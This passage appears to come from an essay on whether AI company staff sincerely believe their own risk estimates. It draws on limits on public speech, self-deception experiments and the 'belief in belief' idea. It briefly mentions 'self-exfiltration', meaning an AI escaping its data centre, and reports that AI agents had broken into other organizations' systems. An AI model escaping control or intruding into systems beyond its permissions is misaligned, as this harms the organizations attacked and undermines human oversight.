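Some of leogao's other observations suggest that money is only part of what shapes behaviour. Quite a few senior people no longer care much about getting richer, and want to achieve something great or help to shape the future. Safety researchers find it much easier to get support for work that also improves the product or prevents an embarrassing failure. As a result, a researcher who sincerely fears future systems may do little about them and spend years improving how the current chatbot behaves.

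Another commenter thought the post had underrated a simpler explanation, the race justification, in which staff approve of a risky decision because they think their company's bankruptcy would give power to someone worse. Someone also warned that the theory could become impossible to disprove, because if a survey found no bias in hiring, a critic could say that the bias worked through something more indirect, such as "culture fit". One reader suggested questions that are easier to check, such as how many of the employees who openly disagreed with their company's direction were still there two years later.

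### What staff can say in public

In an online discussion before the warnings of September 2026, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind described the usual limits on what employees can say publicly. Large companies generally let an employee talk to journalists only if they trust that person not to say something that could become a hostile headline. Press offices often ask for the right to edit a podcast, and hosts tend to agree because they want to interview other employees later. An employee who causes trouble will probably not get permission again. Staff learn to say "self-exfiltration" when they mean an AI escaping from its data centre, because jargon is harder to turn into a scandal.

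The researcher considered this normal for a large company, and thought listeners should assume that anyone representing such a company isn't fully speaking their mind. Loyalty to colleagues was another reason to hold back. If one safety researcher embarrassed the company, executives might come to see all safety researchers as radical troublemakers and stop listening to them. A former OpenAI employee recalled a vague fear of speaking publicly even when losing the job wouldn't have mattered much.

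The researcher was debating a campaigner for a worldwide halt to AI development. The campaigner wanted AI company staff who would prefer that everyone stop to say so, at least briefly, whenever they appeared in public. The campaigner saw a huge difference between saying that AI is risky and asking governments to shut down every developer, including one's own employer. Elected officials had noticed that company staff said only that AI is risky, and some officials doubted that the staff meant it. An expert who talks cheerfully about technical work for an hour also gives the impression that scientists have the problem under control. The campaigner thought that if a company punished even a friendly aside about stopping, its safety staff were making it look respectable and should probably work elsewhere.

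The researcher replied that a press office's job is to protect the company's image, so its rules are weak evidence of how the people who build and test models will behave. The researcher also argued that if Geoffrey Hinton's warnings hadn't changed policy, a handful of less famous employees wouldn't either, and they would annoy the executives they needed to persuade. The researcher thought an internal memo might do more good, and would have been shocked if more than 50 employees across the industry had been willing to ask for a shutdown. The campaigner thought 12 respected people at one company would be enough to make it easier for others to speak.

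Later events partly support the campaigner. After Coxon resigned and Hubinger backed him, others spoke up within days. But someone in the discussion had argued that seeing what AI can do changes people's minds more than hearing a few brave colleagues speak out, and by then AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems. The researcher may also have been right about the stronger statement, since even Pacing the Frontier didn't call for shutting down the signatories' employers.

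These limits make a calm interview weak evidence that the speaker is unworried. Suppose 90% of unworried employees and 70% of worried ones would sound calm in an approved interview. A listener who starts out 50% confident that the speaker is worried should then drop only to 44%. Social pressure can also hide a lack of worry. At a company that recruits people who fear AI, someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated may prefer not to say so to colleagues.

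### Experiments on self-deception

Interests can affect what people believe as well as what they say. Batson and colleagues (1997), in *In a Very Different Voice*, asked female students to assign one task to themselves and another to a second participant. One task offered a chance to win a prize, and the other was dull. In the first of three small studies (80 students in total), 16 of 20 gave themselves the better task. In the second, the researchers suggested that a coin toss would be fair and provided a coin. Ten of the 20 participants flipped it, and nine of those ten got the better task. With a fair coin, at least nine of ten flips would favour the flipper only about 1% of the time. Those who flipped the coin still rated their decision as more moral than those who didn't flip it rated theirs.

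Participants may have forgotten to decide beforehand which side of the coin meant what. In a follow-up, *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), the team labelled the coin to rule this out, but the results were still unfair. Using a mirror to make participants more self-aware did produce fair results. But when nothing had reminded them of the moral standard before they acted, self-awareness led them to adjust the standard to fit their behaviour.

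Other experiments show that people's interests can distort their judgements of fact. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series in which one person in each pair played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 and the other played the car driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages about the case and guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy. They then tried to agree on a settlement, and lost money for every five minutes they took.

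To test whether having a side caused the bias, the team told some pairs which side they were on before they read the papers and told others only afterwards. People should find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made, as Autor (2006) explains in the lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Pairs who knew their side before reading settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment and found the same pattern, but the effect was substantially smaller.

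*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a later version of the experiment in which the bias was large. The judge had awarded $30,560, and the motorcyclists' guesses of the award were on average $21,783 higher than the drivers'. When the researchers had each side first list the weaknesses in its own case, the gap shrank to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. In earlier work, only telling people about the bias had made no difference, because they expected it in their opponent but thought they were immune.

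*Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), by Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele, tests whether people convince themselves in order to convince others. In the main experiment, 288 people took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by persuading others, face to face, that they had done well. Before meeting anyone, all participants privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, and the researchers rewarded accurate estimates.

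Since half the participants must be in the top two, an unbiased group would give an average of 50%.

| Experiment | Told they could earn money by persuading | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (288 people) | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Follow-up (400 people) | 60.8% | 54.4% |

Everyone was overconfident, and the prospect of persuading others made them more overconfident. The main result stops being statistically significant if one unusually modest participant is left out, but the larger follow-up supports it. The researchers also gave participants partly random feedback, which raised some people's confidence by luck. Each extra percentage point of confidence raised the ratings they received by about a third of a point.

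Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) independently found the same effect. Participants who expected to persuade others produced it by looking for information in a way that was likely to flatter them. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, where organizers assign sides at random, and found that debaters came to believe factual claims that helped their side. The effect was smaller than in the laboratory, but it persisted despite an hour of hearing the other side and a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy.

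### What carries over to AI companies

None of these studies tested AI developers. Most used students or small sums of money, and the beliefs they measured concerned a recent test or a traffic accident. In their research review *Modelos económicos del optimismo*, Caballero and López-Pérez find compelling evidence that preferences shape beliefs, but much weaker support for specific economic models of how this happens. So preferences probably shape the beliefs of people at AI companies too, but nobody knows whether holding millions of dollars in shares would change a person's estimate of extinction risk by one percentage point or by 20.

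In some ways self-deception is easier at an AI company than in the laboratory. The researchers paid people to be accurate, whereas an engineer earns nothing for an accurate p(doom). A catastrophe could kill the engineer, but one engineer's opinion has almost no effect on whether it happens, so a comfortable belief adds almost nothing to their own risk. The evidence is also more ambiguous than the papers in a court case, and there will be no judge's award to show who was right. Even frequent correction may not help much. American football fans who predicted results every week of the 2008 season were as over-optimistic about their favourite teams after four months as after four weeks.

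It isn't obvious which beliefs pay would encourage. People at AI companies have to persuade investors that AI will be powerful, recruits that the company is careful, and regulators that the risks are manageable. Only the last of these would clearly lower their p(doom), the probability they assign to an AI catastrophe. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% shows that a well-paid person can hold an alarming belief. Pay may have more influence on people's belief that their own presence makes the technology safer, because that belief lets them keep their salary with a clear conscience while still fearing the technology.

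The coin studies suggest that a company that interprets its dangerous-capability test results after choosing a launch date may wrongly feel that it has been fair, as the students did. It may also revise a standard just before the standard becomes burdensome. Anthropic narrowed its security requirement eight days before it had to apply it. This is consistent with self-deception, but also with an honest company discovering a flaw only when it came to use the rule.

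An employee can therefore pass every test of honesty and still hold a belief that their pay helped to form. They could repeat it under oath, write it in a private diary and bet on it, because these tests compare what people say with what they believe. Detecting the influence of pay requires comparing people who receive it with people who don't. For example, researchers could ask job applicants for their p(doom) before the applicants knew whether they had been hired, and ask again a year later. If the estimates fell among those who got the job but not among those who narrowly missed it, the job would be the likely cause. That wouldn't prove self-deception, since the new employees might have learned something reassuring.

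A 2024 proposal would have companies pay cash instead of shares to the staff who decide whether a model is safe. This would cheaply remove one source of bias, but not the wish to please colleagues or to feel that one's career has been well spent.

### Belief in belief

Some professed fears may not be beliefs in the usual sense. In *Breaking the Spell* (2006), a book about religion, the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that many people have "belief in belief", meaning that they think it is good to believe in God, whether or not they do.

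Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in a 2007 essay, using Carl Sagan's story of someone who claims to have a dragon in the garage. When visitors see nothing, the owner says the dragon is invisible. When they offer to throw flour in the air to show its outline, the owner immediately replies that flour passes through it. The owner must expect the garage to look exactly as it would without a dragon, or they wouldn't have the right excuse ready each time. But they may sincerely think that they believe in the dragon, so this isn't ordinary lying.

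Similarly, an employee of a company founded on fear of AI might think that responsible people take extinction seriously, and so say "20%" when asked how likely it is. They would be expressing what sort of person they want to be rather than what they expect to happen. An executive could express optimism for a similar reason, thinking that a leader ought to believe the problem is solvable because the staff need hope.

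People who say they fear AI have good reasons to turn down many bets and to stay in their jobs, so having excuses ready is a poor sign that they are insincere. A better sign might be an estimate of the risk that never changes. Someone who is really forecasting should change their estimate at least slightly when a safety method fails or a treaty becomes more likely. Someone who gives the same 20% through several years of surprises may be repeating it out of habit or to show that they are serious.

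### The interests of the critics

People who accuse AI companies of bad faith have interests of their own. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the companies' public writings "heavy on spin and short on substance" and advise policymakers not to give the companies' leaders any influence, though they also tell readers to examine the companies' arguments for themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to promote, and after many years of warnings they would find it painful to conclude that the danger was small.

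Safety groups also depend on donors who fear a catastrophe. These groups compete for grants and attention with critics who think talk of extinction distracts from discrimination or deepfakes. Coxon kept his OpenAI shares, and investors who dismiss the danger often own shares in AI companies too.

Selection affects campaigners as much as it affects developers' staff. In the imagined job market, suppose engineers who put the risk at 5% or more go to work for safety groups. Their average estimate is 6%, compared with 2% at the developer, and again nobody is lying. The example assumes that the true risk is halfway between these averages, but in reality one side could be right and the other badly wrong.

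A campaigner's salary is tiny compared with the $30 billion that Greg Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth. But €15 was enough to shift beliefs in the laboratory, and reputation and friendship can matter more to people than money. Both sides could easily try listing the weaknesses in their own case, which worked for the pairs arguing over the motorcycle accident. An executive could publish the best reasons for stopping, and a campaigner could publish the best reasons for thinking the risk is small.
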